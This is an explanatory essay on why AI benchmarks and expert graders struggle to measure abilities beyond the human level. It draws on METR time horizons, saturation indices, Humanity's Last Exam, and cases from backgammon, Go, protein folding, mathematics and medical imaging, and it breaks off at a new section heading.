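METR thinks that on most tasks agents improve quickly at first and then level off, while people keep making progress, so beyond some budget it is better to hire a person. It tried measuring this budget on a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where each 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. An agent limited to $10 of tokens would be at a great disadvantage. The measure has no finite value if the agent does better than people at every budget.

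AISI keeps its limit of 2.5 million tokens partly because tracking progress over time requires giving each model the same budget, although it knows that the limit understates what models can do. It now also tests models at several larger budgets and is trying to define a minimum informative budget, at which a model has stopped solving new tasks. Below that budget, a model may fail just because it needed more tokens.

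Shorter tests may replace some of the long ones. Jorgensen and colleagues could distinguish successive generations of models using 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens, whereas the full evaluation used five runs on each of 107 tasks, with 50 million tokens per run. But they found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model could complete, and evaluators are most likely to miss those abilities.

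## Why do tests lose sight of ability above the human baseline?

A larger token budget lets a model show more of its ability, but only up to the level of the hardest task in the test. People write the tasks, usually check that someone can complete them, and provide the scores that models are compared with. The hardest tasks therefore tend to be about as hard as skilled people can manage in the time an evaluator will pay for. If a model can do harder tasks than these, the test can't measure how much better it is.

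### How a human baseline is made

A human baseline depends on who took the test, how much they were paid, how long they had and which tools they could use. METR gives its contractors much the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, asks them to work as fast as they can, and pays extra for speed or success. About four people typically attempt each task. In Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis, 29% of the 228 tasks had no valid human time, often because too few people had succeeded, so an expert's estimate was used instead.

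Human completion times vary a great deal. In a March 2026 analysis, METR estimated that 80% of individual times fell within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. A task listed at three hours based on one person's attempt might really take one hour or nine. ErnestScribbler calculated that a consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would move every time horizon by a factor of 2.3. The rate at which horizons double changed much less, by under 10% in every version of the analysis.

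Results also depend on whether evaluators use the average person or the best one as the baseline. With the spread METR measured, the fastest of four people would typically take a little under half the group's average time. If METR used the fastest time instead of the average, its time horizons would be less than half as long, even though the models had done the same work.

Older tests of language understanding had cruder baselines. In 2023, Simone Tedeschi and colleagues examined SuperGLUE and SQuAD, two benchmarks on which models had officially overtaken people. They found the comparisons often unfair, partly because people had answered only a small sample of the questions given to the models. In 2025, Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines and concluded that most evaluators still did not design or document them well enough to support firm claims about whether models outperform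 people.

A test can still distinguish between models that have passed the human baseline. If people average 70%, the test may still separate models that score 80% from models that score 90%. It becomes less able to do so as models approach its ceiling, the highest level of ability at which it can tell them apart.

### The mathematics of a ceiling

Suppose that a model's ability is θ and an item's difficulty is d, both on the same scale. In the simplest logistic model, its chance of success is

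P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − d)).

The chance is one half when ability equals difficulty. Statisticians use a quantity called Fisher information to measure how much a result reveals about θ. For this curve, the information from one item is

I = P(1 − P).

An item that the model passes half the time provides 0.25 units of information about its ability, while one it passes 98% of the time provides 0.0196, about a thirteenth as much. Almost any strong model would pass the second item, so a pass does little to distinguish between strong models.

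The information from separate items adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total. For a test of 100 equally difficult items, the figures are:

| Items passed | Standard error of the score | Standard error of the ability estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 points | 0.20 |
| 80% | 4.0 points | 0.25 |
| 90% | 3.0 points | 0.33 |
| 98% | 1.4 points | 0.71 |

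As models improve, their scores become more precise but estimates of their ability become less precise, because a large change in ability hardly moves a score that is already near the top. Going from 50% to 51% takes 0.04 units of ability, but going from 98% to 99% takes 0.70. A reader who sees two models at 98% and 99% will probably think they are almost equal, but the second could be much more capable, or the difference could be luck.

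If a model passes all 100 items on a test, an evaluator can be 95% confident that its failure rate on such items is below about 3%. This puts a lower limit on the model's ability but no upper limit, because a more capable model would have been even more likely to pass every item.

The formula is symmetric, so an item that a model fails 98% of the time also provides only 0.0196 units, and a test that every model fails cannot rank them. The problem is one-sided because models improve while a published test stays the same, so results drift towards the ceiling. Evaluators can also write easier items with little effort, whereas harder ones may need an expert who is difficult to find.

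### METR's time horizon near its limit

METR began measuring tasks by how long they take people partly to avoid this problem. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, notes that a typical benchmark cannot meaningfully compare models as far apart as GPT-2 and o1. Measuring in human time makes such comparisons possible. The newsletter Understanding AI puts GPT-2 at about two seconds and GPT-5 at about three hours, a ratio of 5,400, although Nguyen and Fithian's results show that such ratios are a poor guide to how much harder the tasks are for AI.

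The scale still needs tasks at the top. METR's fitted curve is easier to follow when written with the 50% horizon, h, in place of one of the fitted numbers:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the human time for a task and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A value of about 0.6 roughly matches METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6. With that value, the curve predicts the following success rates:

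| 50% time horizon | Success on 1-hour tasks | Success on 8-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 75% | 46% |
| 12 hours | 82% | 56% |
| 24 hours | 87% | 66% |
| 48 hours | 91% | 75% |
| 96 hours | 94% | 82% |

Each doubling of a model's time horizon raises its score on one-hour tasks by less than the last. Going from 6 to 12 hours adds seven points, while going from 48 to 96 hours adds three. Evaluators would need many tasks lasting several days to distinguish a model with a 48-hour horizon from one with a 96-hour horizon, but the suite had none over 30 hours.

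In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. With 31 tasks, chance can easily shift a success rate by nine points, about as much as doubling the horizon would. Repeated runs only partly reduce this variation, because models tend to succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated.

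The first clear case was Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper limit is 5.5 times the estimate, while the lower limit is a little under half of it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would probably be between 15 and 40 hours. By March, that whole range lay inside the interval for a model already on sale, so the test could not show whether AI had passed the forecast ten months early. Cotra thought the forecast was too low anyway. Opus 4.6 had succeeded at least once on 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours.

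Claude Mythos Preview had a longer estimated time horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long. METR added the model to its chart in May, with the warning about measurements above 16 hours.

#### The estimate can still be too high

When few tasks lie near the limit of a model's ability, the estimate depends more on assumptions about the rest of the curve, and several of these assumptions raise it. An upper limit far above the estimate therefore doesn't mean that the true figure is probably higher.

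METR showed that a strictly better record can lower a model's estimated time horizon. When it changed Opus 4.6's record so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallow, and a shallow curve drops to 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve could stay high for the short tasks and fall more sharply among the long ones.

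Noise in the human times has a similar effect. The tasks with the longest recorded times will include many whose times are too long by chance, so a model that completes them gets too much credit. One method of correcting for this lowered the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%. Leaving out the tasks whose descriptions and solutions are public lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to about seven hours. That drop came almost entirely from a few research tasks on which the model had done very well, apparently legitimately.

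An estimate can therefore be too high even when the test cannot rule out a much higher one. Critics who call the horizons inflated may be right, and so may those who say the suite can no longer measure the best models.

#### After the ceiling

By June, METR had stopped trying to place the newest model on the curve. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release, hoping to quickly set an upper limit on its abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's tests, and METR could not set the limit from testing alone without more hard tasks. It judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgment partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

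The same tests did show that Mythos 5 sometimes misread subtle instructions, and that it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. METR could describe these weaknesses after a few dozen tasks, but it could not say how much further the model's strengths extended.

METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, added longer tasks and open-ended work. Newsroom America reported that models had been "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations a year earlier, and that newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar". Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks leave room to measure further improvement, but METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on work this hard to verify will remain difficult to establish.

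### How common is saturation?

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for the same problem in 60 text-based benchmarks. Most came from developers' own reports and widely cited papers, and 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's age, size, format and origin. They call a benchmark saturated when its leading models' scores are too close to distinguish and near the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. If the scores are that close but could still rise, they call it stagnated.

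Their index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅. The standard error of the difference is approximately

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n],

where n is the number of test items, and the index is

S = e^−((s₁ − s₅)/SE)².

The saturation measure is 1 when the five models have identical scores and approaches 0 as the scores spread out. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated, and older benchmarks were saturated more often than newer ones.

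The exact count of 29 depends on an unusual choice in the formula. Ordinary sampling theory would divide by the number of questions, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by its square root so that a few enormous benchmarks do not dominate. A test with 2,500 questions then counts as if it had 50. If its top five models ranged from 90% down to 85%, the index would be 0.56, which they class as moderate saturation. With the usual formula it would be nearly zero, because a five-point difference on 2,500 questions is very unlikely to be luck. When they tried the usual formula, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same category, out of five. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation changed little, with a correlation of 0.92, so the comparisons between benchmarks are more trustworthy than the count.

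The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling. Five models bunched at 20% could produce a high index value even though none of them has mastered the subject. They might all lack the same ability, and a better kind of model could spread the scores out again.

Keeping the test questions secret did not noticeably delay saturation. This is consistent with models reaching the ceiling mainly by getting better rather than by memorising answers, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could easily have missed a benefit. Open-ended questions did little more than multiple choice to delay saturation. Benchmarks curated by experts took longer to saturate, but the groups compared also differed in age, which could explain part of the difference.

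Akhtar and colleagues point out that if a benchmark was a valid test of a task, near-perfect scores may mean that models can now do the task, so saturation is not always a failure. But scores that level off near the maximum are not evidence that models have stopped improving.

### A test made of failures

Humanity's Last Exam avoided an early ceiling by including only questions that the leading models of the time had failed. The test therefore began as a list of weaknesses, and low first scores were partly a result of this selection.

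Suppose, for example, that a model always answers 60% of the submitted questions correctly, answers another 20% correctly half the time, and never answers the last 20% correctly. It would score 70% overall. If every question it gets right on one attempt is then removed, 30 of each 100 remain: 10 from the middle group and the 20 it can never answer. On a second attempt it would get about five of those 30 right, or 17%. Its score has fallen from 70% to 17% with no change in its ability, because most of the questions it can answer were removed.

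In the real exam, fewer than one in five attempts produced a question that the models failed to answer. The exam's first scores did not reflect this, because they measured performance on questions chosen to be difficult for AI, not on expert questions in general. The best model in early 2025 scored 8% on the full set. A model that wasn't used in the filtering might also have had an advantage over those that were, since nobody had removed the questions only it could answer.

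Scores then rose quickly. GPT-5.2 reached 33%, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, which could use tools. The set-ups differed, so not all of the rise comes from better models. The rise still shows why hard questions are useful for tracking progress. Questions that nearly every model fails provide little information at first but more as models improve, and scores that start near zero take longer to reach the test's ceiling.

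That ceiling may be well below 100%. Corrections by Zhai's team suggested that about a quarter of the exam's text-only questions had an error in the question or the answer. A model that answered every valid question correctly might score only 75% to 80% on the old version, including some flawed questions where its answer happened to match the key. If so, a score of 74% would be close to the maximum, and a better model could score only slightly higher.

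### Harder tasks and open problems

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) explains why the obvious remedy, adding harder tasks, gets expensive. In its model, an item distinguishes best between leading systems when its difficulty matches their ability, and less well if it has leaked into training data. As models improve, evaluators must keep replacing items with harder ones, which fewer and fewer people can write. Private producers also spend too little on this, because most of those who benefit from a good benchmark never pay for it.

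Esposito and Zhang assume, rather than prove, that the cost rises faster and faster with difficulty. Their evidence on the price of expert work comes from micro1, a platform with over a thousand credentialed professionals. But the arithmetic of human baselines also supports this assumption. If four people each spend a 40-hour week on one task, the evaluator pays for 160 hours of skilled work to get a single point on the scale, and some of them may fail. A task that takes a month would cost four times as much. A new model may also make the results obsolete before they arrive.

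Evaluators can avoid the human baseline by using problems that nobody has solved, such as those in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems*. A solution would be strong evidence of ability beyond what people have so far achieved on that problem, and for some problems a proof checker or a program can confirm it without an answer key. But a failure reveals very little, since the problem may be beyond any system for years or may have no solution of the kind requested. Evaluators also have no human solution time with which to place the problem on a scale. Each problem is a good test only once, because later models can learn the solution after someone publishes it.

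### Combined indices

Another approach, Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, combines many benchmarks into one scale. It estimates the difficulty of the benchmarks and the ability of the models together, much as an exam board might link an easy exam and a hard one through students who took both. Evaluators can then compare an old model with a new one even if the two never took the same test. Nguyen and Fithian note that the index gains this range by giving up a unit such as human hours, so its scores are harder to interpret.

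An index cannot recover information that its benchmarks do not contain. If a model scores almost perfectly on 30 easy benchmarks and also takes three hard ones, its position at the top depends almost entirely on the hard ones. If those three all test mathematics and programming, the index will mostly rank the leading models by mathematics and programming.

A test score can also be a poor guide to ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of its index.

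Some forecasters convert index scores into METR-style time horizons to cover models beyond the range of METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam finds that, for an 80% chance of success, these converted horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's estimate from work inside the company and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks being weighted toward tasks that a program can mark, which leave out much of the messiness of real work.

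The two kinds of horizon measure different things. Employees' tasks may depend on knowledge the model was never given, and some may have been impossible, an objection Naam addresses. Still, a 33-fold difference is large enough to show that extending a scale beyond its hardest tasks can overstate ability on everyday work, even if the original tests understated the model's ability on tidy problems.

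### Contests between models

In a contest, models face each other instead of a fixed set of tasks, so the test gets harder as they improve. The Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo developed for chess, gives each player a rating R. Player A's expected score against player B is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A lead of 400 points therefore corresponds to an expected score of 91%. This is the same logistic curve as before, with an opponent in place of an item. A result is most informative when both sides are equally likely to win, so organisers can keep the test informative by pairing models of similar strength. Chess programs passed the best humans long ago, and contests between them still show which is stronger.

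The ratings are relative, however, so they can show that one program beats another but not how far either is above people, unless people also play. A ceiling can also return. The strongest chess programs draw so many games from the normal starting position that organisers often start from unbalanced positions to get decisive results.

Chess also has rules that determine who won. In a contest between two legal arguments or research plans, somebody has to decide which is better, and the ratings can be no more accurate than those decisions. If the judges cannot tell a very good plan from a better one, the stronger model will win only about half the time, and the two models will get about the same rating.

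## Can experts recognise an answer that is better than their own?

Expert judges who mark an answer by comparing it with their own will count a better answer as a mistake, which is worse than failing to notice that it is better.

Suppose that each question has one right answer, that an expert gets a share h of the questions right, and that she accepts a model's answer only if it matches hers. If the model gets a share m right, independently of the expert, and two wrong answers never coincide, its score is

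h × m.

When the expert's accuracy, h, is 90%, a model as good as she is scores 81%. A perfect model scores 90%, and every failure she records for it is her own mistake. A model that copied all her answers, including the wrong ones, would score 100%.

Most experts can often follow an argument they would not have thought of, and change their minds. When they cannot, something outside their judgement, such as a measurement or a calculation, has to settle the matter. Board games show how this works, because the experts have firm opinions and the rules determine who won.

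### TD-Gammon and the opening moves

In backgammon, two players roll dice and race their checkers around a board in opposite directions. A player who lands on a lone opposing checker sends it back to the start. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, built TD-Gammon, a program that learned by playing against itself. It estimates how many points each possible move will win on average and picks the move with the highest estimate. Tesauro gave it some features of the position that experts consider important, but no examples of expert moves to imitate.

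Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, describes a disagreement between TD-Gammon and backgammon experts over three opening rolls: 2-1, 4-1 and 5-1. For 30 years, nearly all experts had used the 1 to "slot", leaving a checker alone on a valuable point in the hope of securing that point next turn. TD-Gammon chose the less risky move of "splitting" the two checkers at the far end of the board.

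Players can settle such disagreements with a rollout. As Tesauro and Galperin describe it in *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*, a program plays a position to the end many times with different dice, choosing the moves for both sides, and averages the points won. A win is worth one, two or three points. If σ is the standard deviation of the result of one game, separating two plays that differ by δ points, at two standard errors, takes about

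n = 8σ² / δ²

games of each play. With the usual mix of single, double and triple wins, σ is about 1.4.

A large difference therefore takes relatively few games to detect. In the final of a 1988 tournament, Joe Sylvester, then the world's highest-rated player, rolled 4-4 and made a play that three world-class commentators approved. TD-Gammon gave a higher rating to a play that went against traditional thinking, and its rollout put that play ahead by nearly a tenth of a point. By the formula, about 1,500 games of each play are enough to detect a difference of that size. A rollout of several thousand games took several hours of computing at the time, and Tesauro reports that most experts accepted the result.

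The openings were much closer. In 1992 the former world champion Bill Robertie published TD-Gammon's rollouts, which favoured splitting. A few leading players tried splitting and did well in tournaments, and others followed. By 1995, according to Tesauro, slotting had almost disappeared from tournament play.

The experts had probably been wrong about only two of the three rolls. Kit Woolsey, one of the world's best players, summarised the results of three programs in *Opening Rolls* (1995). Backgammon Galore's *Rollouts of Opening Moves* gives much more precise figures from 2006, based on 46,656 games for each serious candidate move, played by a later program, GNU Backgammon.

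| Opening roll | Woolsey's verdict, 1995 | Average points after splitting, 2006 | Average points after slotting, 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-1 | About equal | +0.0045 | +0.0088 |
| 4-1 | Splitting clearly better | +0.0024 | −0.0063 |
| 5-1 | Splitting a bit better | +0.0056 | −0.0031 |

With a 2-1, slotting came out slightly ahead. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because a method that reduces the effect of lucky dice kept the standard errors below 0.001. Players who stopped slotting with a 2-1 had given up a good move because they trusted the program too much.

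TD-Gammon had valued the split at +0.006 and the slot at −0.012 for this roll, according to the notes in *Woolsey-Bagai Match*. *ROLLOUTS OF OPENING MOVES FROM EXPERT BG(2.1)* (1994) reports that slotting was also worst in another program's rollouts, for all three rolls, with 27,216 games per move. But a rollout depends partly on the program's own judgement, because the program plays both sides. Woolsey warned that a program might undervalue slotting if it played badly after an opponent hit the slotted checker. Two programs with this weakness could make the same mistake.

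Players could hardly have done better from experience. For the 4-1 and 5-1 rolls, the difference between the two plays in 2006 was 0.0087 points per game, or less than one point in a hundred games. Without the method for reducing luck, a player would need about 200,000 games of each play to detect it. Expert opinion could therefore follow fashion. Woolsey and Bagai note that players traditionally favoured splitting, switched to slotting in the 1970s and 1980s, and returned to splitting in the 1990s.

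Matches against people were also too short to settle how good TD-Gammon was. Its latest version lost to Robertie by one point over 40 games. Luck would typically shift such a total by about nine points, even without the doubling of stakes that players use. Woolsey instead ran rollouts of the difficult decisions in dozens of its games, and concluded that it judged complex positions far better than he did. He also found that people still beat it in some simpler positions that they could calculate. So an expert could recognise a better player, and identify where it was better, once he had a way to check individual moves.

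### What Go players expected of AlphaGo

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory. In October 2015, AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none. DeepMind announced the result in January 2016, two months before a match against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world.

After studying the October games, professionals gave AlphaGo a 5–10% chance of winning each game against Lee, according to the University of Toronto's *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match*. Lee rated the program slightly below himself and predicted a 5–0 or 4–1 win for himself, The Asian Age reported in *Human champion certain he'll beat AI at Chinese board game*. The blog Deep Learning Sky's the Limit (2016) quotes two other top-ranked professionals, Ke Jie and Dongyoon Kang, who also expected Lee to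 win. Kang thought AlphaGo played very well but made huge mistakes in standard situations.

Opinions differed. In Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*, Hajin Lee of the International Go Federation gave each side a 50% chance, while Jonathan Schaeffer, whose program had solved draughts, said he would bet on the human. In *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?*, Uberdude polled members of a Go forum. Of the 113 who voted, 80 expected Lee to win and 23 expected AlphaGo to.

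AlphaGo won 4–1. Even with a 10% chance of winning each game, it would have won at least four of the five only about once in 2,200 matches.

But the professionals may have judged the October games correctly. CNRS News reported that DeepMind's engineers accepted that the October version would have lost to Lee, but said the program had since become much stronger. Fan had also won two of five faster, unofficial games in October, according to RealKM's *How Google's AlphaGo beat a Go world champion*. The program then kept training for five months, and outsiders had no recent games to study. The forecasters' main error was probably to assume that it would improve slowly. Lee had said that the program had not had enough time to catch up, and that he might find it hard to predict a match a year or two later.

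### Move 37

The second game gives better evidence about whether experts can recognise a superior move. On move 37, AlphaGo placed a stone where professionals would almost never consider playing. Michael Redmond, a top-ranked professional commentating in English, called it very strange and said he did not know whether it was good or bad. His fellow commentator, Chris Garlock, thought it was a mistake. Lee left the room for a few minutes and took almost 16 minutes to reply, according to the Daily Herald's *What AlphaGo's sly move says about machine creativity*.

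Google DeepMind (2026) gives a simpler account, in which professional commentators at first thought the move was a mistake. Redmond, the only professional of the two commentators, actually suspended judgement, which is the right response to a move one does not understand. An expert grader who could only mark answers "right" or "wrong" could not do the same.

Google put the chance that a human would play move 37 at 1 in 10,000. The estimate came from a part of AlphaGo that had learned to predict human moves. AlphaGo used these predictions to guide its search, but could still play an unlikely move if the search showed that it led to better results.

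The 1 in 10,000 figure measures how unusual the move was, and most moves that people almost never play are bad. Google gave the same figure for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which set up his only win. AlphaGo had not predicted it, so a strong program can miss a good move for much the same reason people do.

AlphaGo's win in the second game doesn't prove that move 37 was good, because the game had 210 other moves. DeepMind says that about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it, but DeepMind has an interest in that account. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) is a more independent check. It reports that KataGo, a later program, would have made one other exchange first and then played the same move.

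AlphaGo's moves were hard for people to judge partly because it tried to maximise its chance of winning, however small the margin. It would choose a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80% chance of winning by 20 points. People often use the margin to judge who is ahead, so some of its safe moves looked like errors to them. An early move in the fifth game also looked like a mistake, and Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) left open whether it was one.

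*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) used a Go program to grade more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. It found that professionals made significantly better decisions and played more new moves after programs surpassed people. Since a program did the grading, players could have raised their scores partly by copying programs' habits, but those habits are probably worth copying because such programs reliably beat people.

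### When the check is ready beforehand

Biologists recognised the strength of another DeepMind program, AlphaFold 2, almost at once. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. In 2020 it entered CASP14, a contest in which research groups predict the shapes of proteins before laboratory measurements of them are published. Independent assessors compare the predictions with the measurements. AlphaFold's median score was 92.4 on a scale from 0 to 100, where about 90 is roughly as accurate as a laboratory measurement.

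The assessors could compare AlphaFold's predictions with measurements, so they didn't need to find the predictions plausible. The comparison was easy only because laboratories had already determined the structures, which can take years for one protein. Even these measurements were imperfect. CASP's organisers later reported that AlphaFold's predictions had helped researchers solve four structures they had been unable to finish, and improve one they had already solved.

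### The Jacobian conjecture

Mathematicians can sometimes check an answer without earlier measurements. The Jacobian conjecture concerns functions that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant of such a function measures how it stretches or shrinks space near each point. If the determinant is never zero, two points that are close enough together cannot land on the same spot. The conjecture was that distant points could not land on the same spot either.

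On 20 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions that he had found with the AI model Claude Fable. The announcement was a casual social media post, which Monash Lens quotes in the title of *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'*. The function is

F(x, y, z) = ( (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy), y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z ).

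Its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). A reader can check the second point with school algebra. There, xy = −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2, and the first coordinate is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. The same method gives zero for the other two coordinates. The determinant takes longer to check by hand, but Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* gives a short program that checks the example.

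Finding the function was far harder than checking it. The mathematician Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the determinant could have had about 1,300 terms besides the constant, and all of them had to cancel. A general polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao thought a brute-force search was highly unlikely to find such an example, but he called the verification "extremely quick".

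Experts took less than a day to recognise that the counterexample was correct. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) date their computer-checked proof to 20 July too, and note that others checked the example in different software that day. These checks did not require anyone to understand why the example worked. A day later, Tao posted a derivation of it from the multiplication of simple polynomials, but wrote that one step still lacked a fully satisfying geometric explanation.

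Anyone who relied on memory could still misjudge the result. A couple of days after the discovery, John D. Cook's *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) asked Claude what mathematicians had believed before the counterexample. Claude, which had not been given the function to check, replied that no counterexample existed and that the problem was still open. A model used as a grader could make the same mistake if it compared a new result with what it had learned in training.

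### Doctors as judges

In medicine, experts often have to judge an answer long before the outcome is known, and cancer screening shows that they can be wrong when a model is right. Kristina Lång and colleagues (2021) collected the earlier screening images of 429 Swedish women who had been told that their scans were clear, but whose cancer was found before their next screening. An AI system gave 143 of the images its highest risk score. In 83 of these, it correctly marked where the cancer was, and radiologists who looked again agreed that there had been at least slight signs of it.

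An evaluator grading the system against the original readings would have counted those 83 as false alarms. But every woman in the study had cancer, so the study cannot show how many healthy women the system would have flagged. The radiologists who looked again also knew there was a cancer to find.

Doctors may also fail to benefit from a model that outperforms them. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Those who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those with conventional resources, while GPT-4 alone scored about 92%. Some doctors may have rejected its good suggestions. Some may also never have seen its best answers, because they wrote their own prompts, while the researchers used a carefully prepared one for GPT-4 alone. The experts who marked the cases, without knowing who had written which answer, did give GPT-4 alone a higher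 score than either group of doctors.

Other experts have preferred a model's answers to those of their own profession. John Ayers and colleagues (2023) took 195 patients' questions that doctors had answered on an online forum, and had ChatGPT answer them too. Health professionals compared the answers without being told which were ChatGPT's, and preferred ChatGPT's in 79% of 585 evaluations. But ChatGPT's answers were about four times as long, the doctors were volunteers writing short replies, and nobody checked which advice would have helped the patients more. The evaluators may have preferred ChatGPT's answers for their medical content, their politeness or their length.

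Fixed reference answers can fail like expert graders, as the audits of Humanity's Last Exam showed.

### The cost of checking

These cases suggest that how soon people recognise a strength depends largely on how quickly they can check it. The Jacobian counterexample took minutes to check, and mathematicians accepted it the same day. A rollout took hours of computing, and backgammon players changed their openings within about three years. People could check Move 37 independently only once a later program was available, and could confirm the findings from the screening images only once the patients' cancers appeared.

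The size of the advantage also matters. In a rollout, halving the difference between two plays quadruples the number of games needed to detect it, and GNU Backgammon's rollouts of all the openings took more than seven months. The size of the difference explains why experts could quickly accept TD-Gammon's 4-4 play but got the 2-1 opening wrong. Experts may therefore take longer to recognise that a model is better than they are if its advantage is small, even on the same task.

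An ability that is expensive to check could remain in doubt much longer if nobody has a reason to test it. AlphaFold's predictions would have been expensive to check from scratch, but laboratories had already paid for the measurements for their own reasons. AlphaGo's match was expensive to stage, but DeepMind wanted a public test and put up a million-dollar prize. People must also trust the check. Woolsey accepted rollouts in general but knew where the programs' weaknesses might distort them.

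When answers are hard to check, experts can go on giving an AI undeserved credit as well as overlooking its abilities. The professionals in Ayers and colleagues' study recognised apparently better answers without any outside check, but without one they could also have preferred answers that only sounded better.

The examples from backgammon, Go and mathematics probably make experts look better at correcting themselves than they are, because in each case a way to check the answer eventually became available. When there is never a way to check, a better answer that an expert marked wrong stays on record as the model's mistake, and nobody can count how often this happens.

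## Which abilities were missed because nobody tested for them?

People write tests for things they can do themselves or expect a machine to do. A test for a system that reads X-rays will therefore check whether it detects disease, because that is what radiologists look for. If the system can also detect something that no radiologist has ever looked for, the test will not reveal it, however good the grading is.

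### Race in medical images

Several studies had found that image-reading networks diagnosed chest X-rays less accurately for some racial groups than for others. This was puzzling because radiologists generally assumed that an X-ray hardly ever reveals a patient's race. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) therefore trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race.

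They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC). For Black patients, this is the chance that the network gives a randomly chosen Black patient a higher "Black" score than a randomly chosen patient of another race. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On X-rays, the networks reached 0.91 to 0.99, even at hospitals whose images they had not trained on.

The team could not find out what the networks were detecting. Body mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and age, sex, diagnoses and build together gave at most 0.65. The networks still did well on images filtered so heavily that the team's radiologists could not tell they were X-rays. But when the team trained a network on data with an equal mix of diseases, the AUC fell to 0.75. Differences in disease may have mattered more than the other checks suggest, unless the balanced dataset was smaller and that caused the drop.

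Two of the three chest X-ray collections had been public since 2019, and the first version of the study, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), appeared in July 2021, so the ability to identify race from these images went unnoticed for about two years. A few people had looked for it, however. A 2020 study with 1,296 chest X-rays got an AUC of only 0.66 for race, and *Reading Race* also mentions a network for knee X-rays that could not identify race at all.

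In an experiment in that version, the researchers took a network trained to detect disease, replaced its last layer, and trained only the new layer to predict race. The retrained network reached an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients. A diagnostic network can therefore contain information about race that its output never shows, although this does not prove that it uses the information to make diagnoses.

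Later work confirmed the ability but made it look less mysterious. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022), Duffy, Clarke and colleagues tried the same thing with ultrasound videos of the heart. Their network predicted sex well, but its AUC for race was only 0.63 to 0.71 at a second hospital. They could move the AUC for race anywhere from 0.53 to 0.85 by changing how age and sex were distributed across racial groups in the training data. The network was probably inferring race from age and sex. Duffy and colleagues warn against concluding that races are biologically distinct, but they do not extend their explanation to X-rays.

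*The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Lotter, which found that the way a chest X-ray is taken influences how well AI recognises race. According to Everyday AI, MIT researchers found that the models best at predicting demographics had the largest gaps in diagnostic accuracy between groups.

### Sex in retinal photographs

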